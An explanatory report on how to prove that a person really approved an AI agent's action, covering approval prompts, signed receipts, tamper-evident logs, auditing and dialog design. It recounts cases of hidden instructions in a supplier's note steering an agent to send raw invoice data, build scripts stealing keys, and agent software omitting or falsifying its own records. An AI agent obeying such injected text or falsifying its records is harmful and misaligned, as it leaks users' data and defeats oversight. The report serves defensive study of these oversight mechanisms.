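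The standard is well advanced but not final. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), dated 2 July, is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, the stage at which browser makers try out a specification. Chrome and Edge support it, while Firefox and Safari do not, according to Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation*. In a February 2026 message quoted by Jacobs (2026), Darwin Yang of Google announced a new confirmation dialog for desktop computers and the launch of browser-bound keys. These extra keys stay with one browser, so they give some evidence of which device the user was on. The system covers only payments, so it cannot be used to approve other agent actions, such as deleting a database.

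Hardware wallets can in principle display any transaction, but until recently many showed only raw data. Clear signing is meant to fix this with files called descriptors, which tell wallets how to turn a given kind of transaction into readable text. The hardware wallet maker Ledger introduced the idea in 2023 and handed the standard to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026, according to Ledger's *Clear Signing*. Anyone may submit a descriptor, independent reviewers can vouch for it, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*.

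Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that coverage depends on voluntary participation and that the standard doesn't guarantee safety. If nobody has written a descriptor for a transaction, the signer still sees raw data. A wrong descriptor may be worse, because it shows the signer a clear but false sentence, while raw data at least looks unfamiliar. A relying party would need to know both which transaction the wallet signed and which descriptor it used.

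The software behind a dedicated screen can also be faulty. In August 2026, Ledger fixed a flaw in its Ethereum app that allowed the data waiting to be signed to differ from the details on the device's screen (Faridi, 2026, *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*). An approval made with the older version is weaker evidence than one made with the fixed version, even though the signatures look the same. An approval record should therefore include the version of the software that displayed the text.

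### When an accurate prompt hides the effect

An approval prompt can show a command accurately without showing what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that asks to run a routine build command. The project depends on a malicious software package, and building the project runs a script that reads the user's private login key and changes the system's settings. The prompt shows the exact command but not the key or the settings, because they aren't part of the command.

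The YoloFS file system lets an agent's command run first and asks the user for approval afterward. It holds back every change the agent makes. When the agent has finished, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either accepts the changes or throws them away. The agent can't accept its own changes. Some effects, such as reading a secret, can't be undone, so the system asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

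Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks that had hidden side effects. Agents that could inspect the results of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so it was up to the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

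This kind of approval is better evidence because it refers to changes that have already happened in the held-back copy. If the list includes a deleted folder, the user at least had the chance to see it. The method works for files but not for actions that take effect outside the computer, such as sending $2,400,000, because the user can't see the result before deciding whether to go ahead.

### Showing the consequence

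Sometimes the command is readable and its direct effect is clear, but the harm depends on what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval card built from the payload would look fine.

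Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the proposed message would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The prompt leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the rule.

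In a study published in November 2026, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The fullest log and the new prompt contained the same facts, so any difference in results between them would come from how the facts were arranged.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
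|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| Parameters, user's rules and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The new arrangement did better than the log, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and hadn't registered it in advance. For violations that depended on several linked steps, where the new arrangement should have helped most, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

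The second row also gives some idea of how people might respond to a card drawn from the payload. People who saw the exact parameters still approved 43% of the unsafe requests, while the language models in the other study approved 2% of the attacks. This gap is weak evidence about how people compare with models, because the studies used different requests and many of the violations shown to people were invisible in the parameters. But an accurate card alone is no reason to expect a 98% catch rate.

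As in the earlier experiments with people, the conditions made it easier to pay attention, because half the requests were bad and sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. Even so, people took about twice as long over the new prompt as over the short description and found it more tiring. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals a day would take 55 minutes, so a company could use such prompts for only a small share of its agents' actions.

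In this design, a monitoring program produces the statement of consequences. It records what the agent did and which files the agent made from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. In 120 test cases with a violation, the program detected 107, missed 7 and reported in 6 that it lacked the evidence to decide. It also raised false alarms in 5 of 120 harmless cases. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with the full record and 51 with only part of it.

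The researchers also let the program block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models as agents, the number of runs with a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. The agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Asking a person adds little when a program can decide a case this reliably, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the program lacks evidence.

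If the program misses a violation, the reviewer gets a reassuring but incomplete summary, and may trust it more than a long log. All the summaries in the study were correct, and Hossain and colleagues want to test next whether reviewers notice wrong ones. Anyone who later relies on such an approval will need the recorded events as well as the summary, to check that the summary was accurate and complete.

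## Records that an outsider can check

Jordan Chen's signature and a copy of the approval card are weak evidence for the bank if both exist only in a database that Chen's employer can edit. An approval receipt is meant to solve this with a signed record that an outsider can check without trusting the system that collected the approval.

### What an opponent can object to

Claude Code keeps a fairly typical record. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can export the time of each permission decision, a sequence number, the tool's name, the answer and where the answer came from. The last field lets an auditor tell standing grants, which come from a saved setting, from approvals a person gave individually. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, adds that the events include the user's email address. But users have to turn the export on, and by default it leaves out the tool's parameters,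 so an auditor could learn that a user accepted a shell command but not which one.

Even if a log is complete, an opponent can object that the company could have edited it and that the times come from the company's own clock. Logs can also lose entries by accident. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did.

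*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of coding agents with a separate log kept outside the agents' software. The records from SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the program rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the records looked complete.

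Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. In one study, researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to find the altered copies. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The model that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

### The parts of a receipt

A stronger record adds a separate piece of evidence for each objection:

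| Part | Objection it answers | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | "I approved a different transfer" | The system that will run the action |
| Signed approval | "The company wrote this itself" | The approver |
| Proof of enrolment | "That isn't Chen's key" | The approver's organization, or the bank |
| Trusted time | "Someone signed this later and backdated it" | A log or timestamp service outside the company |
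| Place in an append-only log | "Someone changed the record afterward" | A log that outsiders monitor |
| Record of execution | "The system did something else" | The service that received the action |

Together, the company and Chen can produce the payload, the signature and the enrolment proof. The other parts are much more convincing if they come from somebody else.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

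An append-only log accepts new entries but is built to expose any change to old ones. Suppose such a log has four entries:

1. Chen approves a refund.
2. Chen refuses a payment to a new supplier.
3. Chen and a colleague approve the $2,400,000 transfer.
4. The colleague approves the payroll.

In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest before it. If H is the digest function and e1 to e4 are the entries, then:

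```
h1 = H(start value, e1)
h2 = H(h1, e2)
h3 = H(h2, e3)
h4 = H(h3, e4)
```

If an administrator changes the refusal in entry 2 to an approval, h2 no longer matches. Correcting h2 breaks h3, and correcting h3 breaks h4. But an administrator who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate all three digests, and the new chain will pass every check. As Kodathala notes, detecting such a rewrite requires a copy of the latest digest stored where the administrator can't change it. If the bank saved h4 last night, it will see that the rewritten chain ends with a different digest.

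Verifying a chain also can't detect that its end is missing, because entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain without entry 4. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, showed this with a system that decides whether agents' actions may run. Shaw set the database to confirm new entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it in five test runs. The crashes destroyed the records of 7 decisions that the system had already sent out, but every chain still passed verification.

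Chains are inconvenient for showing an outsider a single entry. To connect entry 3 to h4, the bank would also have to see the payroll entry. In *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions locally, each receipt contains the day's chain up to the chosen entry. The receipt omits later entries, so it couldn't show that Chen withdrew the approval ten minutes afterward.

A Merkle tree avoids this problem by combining digests in pairs:

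```
a = H(e1)   b = H(e2)   c = H(e3)   d = H(e4)
left  = H(a, b)
right = H(c, d)
root  = H(left, right)
```

To prove that the transfer is in the log, the company gives the bank entry 3 and two digests, d and left. The bank calculates c from the entry, right from c and d, and the root from left and right, then compares the result with the root that the log's operator signed. This method, called an inclusion proof, keeps the other entries private. In Schrock's example, the receipt for the transfer is at position 88,412 in a log of 90,210 entries. A proof in a log of that size needs at most 17 digests.

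A checkpoint is the operator's signed statement of the log's root and size. A dishonest operator could sign two conflicting checkpoints. The bank might receive a tree in which entry 2 is a refusal, while the auditor receives one in which it is an approval. Both inclusion proofs for the transfer would work, so the bank and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

Outside organizations called witnesses make this harder by signing a checkpoint after confirming that it extends the last one they accepted. Schrock's draft recommends witnesses but doesn't count several programs run by the same operator as independent.

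| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain with its latest digest kept outside | Merkle log with honest witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The operator rewrote the whole log | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The last entry disappeared | Misses it | Detects it if the saved digest covers the entry | Detects it if a witnessed checkpoint covers the entry |
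| Two readers got different logs | Misses it | Detects it if they compare digests | Detects it if both require the witnesses' signatures |
| Nobody logged the approval | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Much of this technology is in everyday use for other purposes. Certificate Transparency logs the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and Sigstore does something similar for software. Amazon's CloudTrail service adds digests to cloud activity logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on the CloudTrail digests requires trusting AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute. The public logs also depend on their designated operators.

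### Actions that nobody logged

Suppose the company claims that a person approved every transfer over 100,000 dollars in June. Its log lists 12 such transfers, each with a valid approval. If the company had made a thirteenth without approval and left it out, the log would be identical, so an auditor who reads only the log can't confirm the claim.

Zhao (2026) proves this in general in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they look the same whether or not the log leaves out a transfer. The auditor needs a record kept by someone else, such as the bank's list of payments. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments sent to outsiders, but the mail gateway's record shows four.

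Disproving such a claim is easier. The company's claim is false if the bank's list includes even one transfer with no approval in the log, provided the log is complete. In another of Zhao's cases, a storage migration has destroyed the log for the relevant hour. The right verdict is then "undecidable", with the lost log reported as a separate failing.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a log kept outside an agent's software helps detect falsified records. They made the software falsify its own record in 28 runs, either by leaving out something the model wrote or by adding something it didn't. The software's own hash chain still passed verification every time. According to Zhao, the outside log exposed all 28 falsifications. In a further test, checks against an outside log caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

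A company can also reduce accidental gaps in its records by saving each decision before acting on it. The system Shaw studied does this, and it returns an error if it can't save. Over 70 runs with crashes, network failures and other faults, every decision it sent out had a record. However, it recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them and 4,548 that arrived too late, so a recorded approval may concern an action that never happened.

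Saving first slows the system. On Shaw's laptop, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, which might be too slow for a large fleet of agents but is far faster than people could approve decisions.

### When the approver signed

Schrock's receipt gives 17:24:40 as the time of Chen's signature, but the signing software fills in that field. A thief who obtained Chen's key in August could sign an approval for another transfer and date it 9 June. The signature would be valid, and nothing in it would show that Chen hadn't made it in June.

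The newest revision of Schrock's draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), acknowledges this problem. A relying party that needs to know whether the signature came before the theft must ask for independent evidence of the order, such as a log checkpoint it had already accepted or a timestamp from an outside service. Without that evidence, the answer must be "indeterminate".

A timestamp service receives a digest, adds the current time and signs both, without seeing the payload. The signature proves that the receipt existed by that time, though the receipt could be older. Schrock's approval file limits how early Chen could have signed, because it contains a digest of the most recent receipt in the log. Nobody could have known that digest before the earlier receipt existed, so Chen must have signed after that receipt and before the checkpoint that includes the new one. The length of this window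 depends on how often the log issues checkpoints.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses the log's time to deal with revoked keys. A receipt counts only if the log accepted it before the key was revoked, whatever date the signer wrote. This rule stops anyone from backdating a receipt after the revocation, but it would also reject a genuine approval that the company was slow to log. If the key was stolen, the rule doesn't catch receipts the thief logs before somebody notices the theft.

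### Checking the transfer offline

Suppose the bank and the company dispute the transfer in 2028, by which time the approval service has closed. The bank has the receipt, the log's public key and a trusted copy of the approver directory's root. It can carry out these steps without a network connection:

1. It repeats the earlier checks of the payload digest, both signatures and the approvers' identifiers, and confirms that the two approval files share a policy digest and an attempt value.
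2. It confirms that the enrolled keys were valid at 17:21:05, when the system issued the request.
3. It follows the inclusion proof to the log's root and verifies the signature on the checkpoint.
4. It confirms that the signing time of 17:24:40 and the completion time of 17:25:02 fall before the 17:36:05 deadline.

If every step succeeds, the bank knows that two enrolled keys signed this transfer and that the receipt was in a log whose root the operator signed. Several questions remain open:

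- Has the company since revoked Chen's key? That may not matter in a dispute about June 2026, but the bank can't use the old receipt to justify a new payment.
- Did another system, with its own list of used approvals, accept the same one?
- Did the log's operator show somebody else a different log?
- Did the money leave?

The bank also needs software that carries out the steps correctly. Schrock's company publishes checking programs in three programming languages, all from the same code repository. An outside developer's program passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but the test collection has since grown.

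### Who signs the receipt

Many recent designs produce "receipts" for agents' actions, but the signatures come from different parties and support different claims.

| Who signs | Example | What the signature supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver | Schrock's draft | An enrolled key approved this exact action | Proposal with the company's own software |
| The agent platform or a gateway | Errico's specification, *CATP* | The platform made this decision | Proposals, though some vendors sell signing gateways |
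| The executing agent | *Verifiability-First Agents* | The agent's software reported making this call | Research proposal |
| The receiving service | Figuera's Sello | This request reached the service | Prototype that no service has adopted |

Platform receipts are the easiest to introduce because the platform already handles every request sent through it. Errico's specification combines the action, its context, the decision and the outcome in one receipt. This receipt can show that the platform recorded an approval by Chen, but the bank has to trust that the platform's record is true. According to Figuera, two vendors, Attested Intelligence and PipeLab, already ship gateways that sign receipts. In both cases, the organization that runs the agent also controls the signing software.

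*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes software that sits between the model and its tools and automatically signs a receipt for each outside call the agent makes. The paper concludes that the agent can't later deny its actions. That holds for calls that pass through the software, but whoever controls the software and its key could leave out a call or record one that never happened.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the receiving service signs instead. It encrypts its receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. An intruder who controls the agent can't forge the service's signature. The work takes only about 0.45 milliseconds per call, but as Figuera acknowledges, services have little reason to adopt the protocol. A service could also help the operator by signing a false receipt. And if the log returned only 10 of an owner's 20 receipts, those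 10 would still pass every check.

For the wire transfer, the bank is the receiving service. Its receipt could show that an instruction for $2,400,000 arrived, and Chen's signature is evidence of Chen's approval, but neither record alone supports both facts. If both refer to the same payload digest, they connect the approval to the instruction the bank received. Neither depends on the agent's own report of what it did.

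*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company Keel API, proposes a partial substitute for cases where the receiver won't sign. One signed record commits to the request before it goes out, and a second records the digest of the request that the system sent. Comparing them would show whether the request changed in between, but the second record doesn't show what the receiver did with it.

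Payment protocols combine signatures from different parties. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a signed mandate records what the buyer authorized, and the merchant signs the checkout. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, calls these signatures strong evidence of what each document contains. The signatures don't show that the cart matched what the buyer had asked for.

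In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a mathematical proof to an action to show that it satisfies a written rule, such as a spending limit. The proof would not show that a person approved the action.

### Keeping refusals and the displayed text

A log that contains only approvals doesn't show how the agent obtained them. If the agent asked for the same transfer four times and Chen refused the first three, a relying party should know that. Under Schrock's draft, a signed refusal permanently closes that request, but the company could still fail to log it. Chen should keep a copy of each refusal, which could show that the company's log is incomplete.

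Some designs don't record refusals. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts that one organization issues when it accepts another's message. Refusals produced no receipt, so the sender couldn't tell from a missing receipt alone whether the other side had refused the message or never received it.

The company also has to keep the text that Chen saw, because Schrock's receipt contains at most a digest of it. Software might be able to regenerate the text from the payload, but only if the company kept the exact display rules it used in June 2026.

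To show a court which account Chen approved, the company also needs the account number itself and the random data that went into its digest.

### Old keys and deleted data

When approvers replace their phones, they get new keys. Schrock's directory keeps the old key with an end date, so the bank can still check a signature from 2026 against the key that was valid then. Deleting old entries could make past approvals impossible to verify.

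Cryptographic methods also weaken with age. If attackers learn to forge the kind of signature that Chen's phone produces, a valid signature will no longer prove much by itself. To prepare, the company can have an outside log or timestamp service record a digest of the whole receipt, using a newer method, while the old one is still secure. This record would show that the receipt existed before forgery became possible.

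Long-lived receipts also create a privacy problem. They identify approvers, and an agent's stated reason for asking may reveal business partners or internal findings. Schrock recommends standard reason codes instead of free text where possible. Append-only logs can also conflict with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, because these logs are useful only if nobody can quietly remove entries.

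A common compromise is to put digests in the log and store the personal data elsewhere. In Kodathala's gateway, the hash chain covers digests of the payloads and the decisions made about them. When the retention period ends, the gateway erases the encrypted payloads and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes verification, but unless another party kept a copy of the payload, the company can show only that somebody approved a payload with a certain digest. The company should therefore keep the payload for at least as long as anyone can dispute the payment, if the law allows.

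A digest can reveal the data behind it. A bank has few enough possible account numbers that a computer could try them all until one produced the right digest. The random data in Schrock's payload prevents this as long as it stays secret, so the company has to erase it along with the account number.

Encryption protects the contents of Figuera's receipts even in a public log. Outsiders can still see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same access token, so they could learn how often an agent uses a particular bank. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the receipts again.

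Chen's identity is harder to erase than the payload. A log can use an identifier such as "jchen-controller" and keep the link to a real person in a separate file. If the company deletes that file, the signature stays valid, but the bank may no longer be able to show whose approval it was.

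## Evidence that the approver examined the action

Auditors had to decide what a reviewer's signature proves long before AI agents began asking for approvals. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. In its 2010 inspections, it found that the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls in 46 of the 309 audits covered. One frequent failing involved controls in which a manager reviews figures. The PCAOB's staff wrote in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a review works.

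The alert deals with reviews such as a monthly comparison of spending with the budget, but the questions that it tells auditors to ask also apply to Jordan Chen's approval of a payment:

| What the auditor examines | The question for Chen's approval |
|---|---|
| Competence and authority | Could Chen recognize a suspicious change of account, and could Chen stop the payment? |
| Information used | Did Chen have the invoice and the supplier's earlier account number, and were they accurate? |
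| Criteria for investigating | Did Chen have to follow up every new account, or only payments above some amount? |
| How the reviewer resolved differences | If the account was new, whom did Chen contact, and what did they answer? |

The criteria matter even if the reviewer is diligent. If the company's rule was to query only wires above $3 million, Chen could have followed it and still let the $2.4 million transfer through.

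In the alert's worked example, the controllers of four branches compare their expenses each month with the previous year's and with a forecast, and investigate any difference above a set threshold. The auditor picks some of these reviews, obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. An auditor could do the same with a sample of Chen's approvals. If the company's criteria required questions about six of the payments, asking about five would show that Chen was reviewing them, but if Chen asked about none, the signatures would be weak evidence of review. A year without a known fraud can't replace this test, because perhaps nobody attempted one. The PCAOB staff likewise say that auditors can't infer from the absence of errors in the accounts that a control works.

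The guidance still stands. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page listed the alert as of December 2025, with a reminder that such documents give the staff's views and are not rules. The standard that the alert explains is now *AS 2201*. Amendments effective 15 December 2026 change one paragraph on planning and add paragraph .99. The agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, current to late November 2026, includes no project to revise the standard, but the staff plan guidance for auditors on how companies use what the regulator calls "super intelligence" in their financial reporting and how auditors use it themselves.

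### Time, refusals and reasons

Repeating a review takes time, so companies also look for signs of attention in data they already have. Ghanem (2026) proposes several such signs in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, including review time and how often a reviewer overrules the machine. The paper is about dividing security work between people and AI models and reports no experiment of its own.

Time on screen is useful mainly for ruling out a review. Nobody can read 800 payments in two seconds, for example. The system sent Chen the request at 17:21:05 and Chen signed at 17:24:40, so Chen had at most 3 minutes and 35 seconds to review it, and may have spent most of that time talking to somebody. A longer review isn't necessarily a better one. In the study of prompts arranged by consequence, people spent longer on the full log than on the rearranged version, but approved more of the unsafe requests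 with the full log.

Like the rejection rate for plans, a refusal rate means little until somebody knows how many requests were bad. Suppose an independent check finds that 2% of the 500 requests Chen answered were bad. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests would refuse about nine of them. Such a reviewer would refuse none with a probability of 0.982 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 9,000, so if Chen refused none, his or her catch rate was almost certainly below 90%. But if only 0.1% of requests were bad, the same reviewer would refuse none about 64% of the time. A refusal rate also loses its value once it becomes a target, because Chen could meet a 2% target by refusing one request in fifty at random.

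A written reason may not show that the approver examined the action, because people often type whatever closes the dialog. *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes an email program that asked users why they wanted to open a risky attachment and opened it only if their answers justified the risk. Users still opened about half of the attachments they should have left alone, which they could do only by giving false or mistaken answers. Anyone reading the saved answers later would have seen an adequate justification for each of these decisions.

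A useful reason for approval contains a fact that was not on the approval card and that somebody else can check. "Reviewed and approved" adds no information to the signature. Chen might instead write, "Called the supplier at 17:22 on the number in our files; they confirmed the new account." An auditor could then check the phone company's records to see whether the call took place. Without such a fact, the reason may only repeat the agent's explanation, or Chen may have asked a language model to write it.

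### Recording a judgement first

Reviewers who see the machine's recommendation first may adopt its mistakes. Ghanem therefore recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing it, and cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design made people rely less on AI. A company can then measure how often reviewers record a judgement first and how often they disagree with the recommendation. Ghanem wants others to test whether the order matters as much when people review AI-written software.

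An approval request is itself a recommendation. When an agent asks Chen to approve a payment of $2,400,000, Chen already knows what the agent thinks the company should pay. To get an independent judgement, the system would have to show Chen the invoice and the supplier's file first, ask for the amount and the account, and then compare Chen's answers with the agent's request. If Chen entered $240,000, the company could catch the mistake before the money left. If Chen entered the right amount and account, the record would contain good evidence that Chen had read the documents for this payment.

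This works only if Chen can't see the agent's figures elsewhere, such as in a notification on the phone's lock screen. It also helps less when the documents are false, because a convincing fraudulent invoice with a new account number can lead both the agent and Chen to the same wrong answer. Asking only for "approve" or "refuse" before revealing the recommendation provides little evidence that the approver examined the action, because someone who always enters "approve" will agree with the agent nearly every time.

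### Seeded requests

An organization can measure the catch rate directly by slipping known bad requests, called seeded items, into the approver's ordinary work. Villamarín Salomón proposes that a company's auditors send employees test emails with attachments the auditors have already classed as unjustified risks. A marker in each message lets the email program recognize the test and score the response, so the auditors don't have to read anybody's real mail.

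Suppose a company sends Chen 20 seeded payment requests over several months and Chen refuses 18, a catch rate of 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 70% to 97% by Wilson's method. Even if Chen had refused all 20, the lower bound would be only 84%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how many good requests Chen approves, so the company should include harmless requests that resemble the bad ones. If Chen approves 97% of the good requests, the results are:

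| Chen's true catch rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | A 1% risk of fraud falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.97 ÷ 0.30 = 3.2 | 0.31% |
| 90% | 0.97 ÷ 0.10 = 9.7 | 0.10% |
| 97% | 0.97 ÷ 0.03 = 32 | 0.03% |

The remaining risk is ten times higher in the first row than in the last, and the test doesn't show which row is right. If Chen refused 180 of 200 seeded requests, the interval would narrow to 85% to 93%, but at one request a week, that would take nearly four years. Pooling results from ten approvers would be much faster, but it would give the company the team's average rather than Chen's rate.

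Even the lowest of these ratios is far higher than the 1.12 estimated earlier for coding agents' permission prompts. But an approval with a ratio of 9.7 may still leave a large risk if the request was already suspicious. If one in five requests to pay a large sum into a new account were fraudulent, Chen's approval would lower the risk from 20% to about 2.5%.

The result can mislead if the seeded requests are easier to spot than real fraud. If auditors invent a supplier with a misspelled name, they test only whether Chen notices misspelled names. They also need cases that everyone agrees are bad. In his paper on reviewer capacity, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 of 125 agent actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. If experienced colleagues disagree about a request, Chen's approval of it is weak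 evidence of a miss.

Approvers may learn to recognize the tests, for instance if the tests always arrive on Mondays. Frequent tests also make bad requests more common and keep approvers alert. That is good for the company, but the measured catch rate applies only while the testing continues. Ghanem counts this exposure as a benefit and suggests tracking the catch rate over time. According to the PCAOB staff, auditors who test a control months before the end of the year must update the result, and asking whether anything has changed is unlikely to be enough for a high-risk control. By the same logic, a seeded test from January is weaker evidence about Chen's approval in June if the workload has doubled since then.

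A seeded payment must also be harmless if Chen approves it. The payment system should block it whatever Chen answers, and its log entry should be marked as a test afterward. Otherwise the company's records will contain signed approvals for payments that never existed.

A good test result is evidence about Chen's habits, but it can't show that Chen examined the transfer of 9 June, because Chen may have been less careful that day. The call to the supplier or the amount entered in advance is evidence about that transfer. A relying party would want both kinds of evidence, since a single approval that looks careful may not be typical of Chen either.

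### What a second approver adds

The company's policy requires two approvals for the transfer, partly so that one person can catch what the other misses. The second approval adds little if neither person catches much. Two people who each approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would both approve about 75% of them (0.864 × 0.864) even if they decided independently. Two approvals would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.26, compared with 1.12 for one, and would lower a 1% risk to 0.80%.

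Two good reviewers can achieve much more, but they seldom make mistakes independently. Ghanem uses a formula from 1980s research on backup software to describe a model that writes code and another that checks it. The same arithmetic applies to two approvers:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance
```

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose Chen and a colleague each miss 10% of frauds. If their misses were independent, only 1% of frauds would get past both. Now suppose that four out of five frauds are crude, and each approver misses 2.5% of these. The rest are well disguised, and each approver misses 40% of them. Each person still misses 10% overall, but together they miss:

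```
0.8 × 0.025 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0325
```

So 3.25% of frauds get past both people, more than three times the rate if their misses were independent, even if the two never speak to each other. Even more could get past if the colleague sees that Chen has already signed and relies on it. A system can prevent that by hiding each person's decision from the other until both have decided.

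Giving the two approvers different jobs also helps. Chen could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the colleague calls the supplier about the account. A forged invoice that fools Chen then has no effect on the call. Ghanem notes that, in theory, sufficiently different methods can do even better than independent ones, because each catches cases that the other tends to miss. For a relying party, two signatures with records of two different checks are much better evidence than two signatures on the same card.

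### Dialogs that are harder to dismiss

A company can try to make people look instead of measuring whether they do. Villamarín Salomón tested two ways of doing this in a dissertation, after first proposing the idea in a 2007 paper with José Carlos Brustoloni. Participants played an office worker handling ten emails, each with an attachment. Two of the attachments were necessary for the job, and the other eight were unjustified risks.

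One version of the email program asked about the attachment, changed the order of the answers each time, and made people wait a few seconds before they could open the file. Thirteen people used ordinary dialogs first and then this version. They accepted 79% of unjustified risks with the ordinary dialogs and 52% with this version, and they still opened nearly all the necessary attachments.

The dialogs in another version warned users that the company's auditors might check their answers, and the program penalized users for accepting unjustified risks. It locked them out of their email for three minutes the first time and six minutes after that, and from the third violation it also took a dollar from their pay. Among the seven people who tried this version, the share of unjustified risks accepted fell from 66% to 27%, and they opened every necessary attachment.

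The true effects are probably smaller than the measured ones, because only people who had accepted at least half of the unjustified risks with the ordinary dialogs went on to use the new ones. Some of them had presumably just had a bad first round and would have improved anyway. The audited version also kept the questions and the changing order of answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the audit. Participants disliked the audited version, rating their willingness to recommend it to a friend at 1.9 out of 5, and some thought the penalties were unfair. In a related experiment with 12 people, praise and small prizes for good decisions reduced bad ones more than the penalties did.

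A company can audit an approval gate by regularly repeating a sample of the approver's reviews. This gives the company evidence of how well the approver reviews actions, and it gives the approver a reason to review them well.

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports much larger experiments on designs that draw the eye to the most important part of a dialog. In one, a website asked 2,277 people, who thought they were reviewing online games, to install a program. The dialog gave the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". The earlier experiment in which only 14% noticed a change to a familiar dialog also tested these designs, with 872 people in all.

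| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" | Likelihood ratio of an installation | Noticed changed text at once, after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 1.0 | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short wait | 31% | 60% | 1.9 | 59% |
| User must retype the key text | 32% | 60% | 1.8 | 74% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the program almost as often when the publisher's name was wrong as when it was right, so their consent carried practically no information. The bright colors helped at first but not after many repetitions. People with the ordinary and colored dialogs saw more repetitions because these dialogs were quicker to dismiss. But even when the researchers stopped the repetitions at 22, about as many as the slower designs allowed, at most 20% of the people with these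 two dialogs noticed the change. A dialog that makes people act before they can continue seems to hold their attention much better than one that only looks striking.

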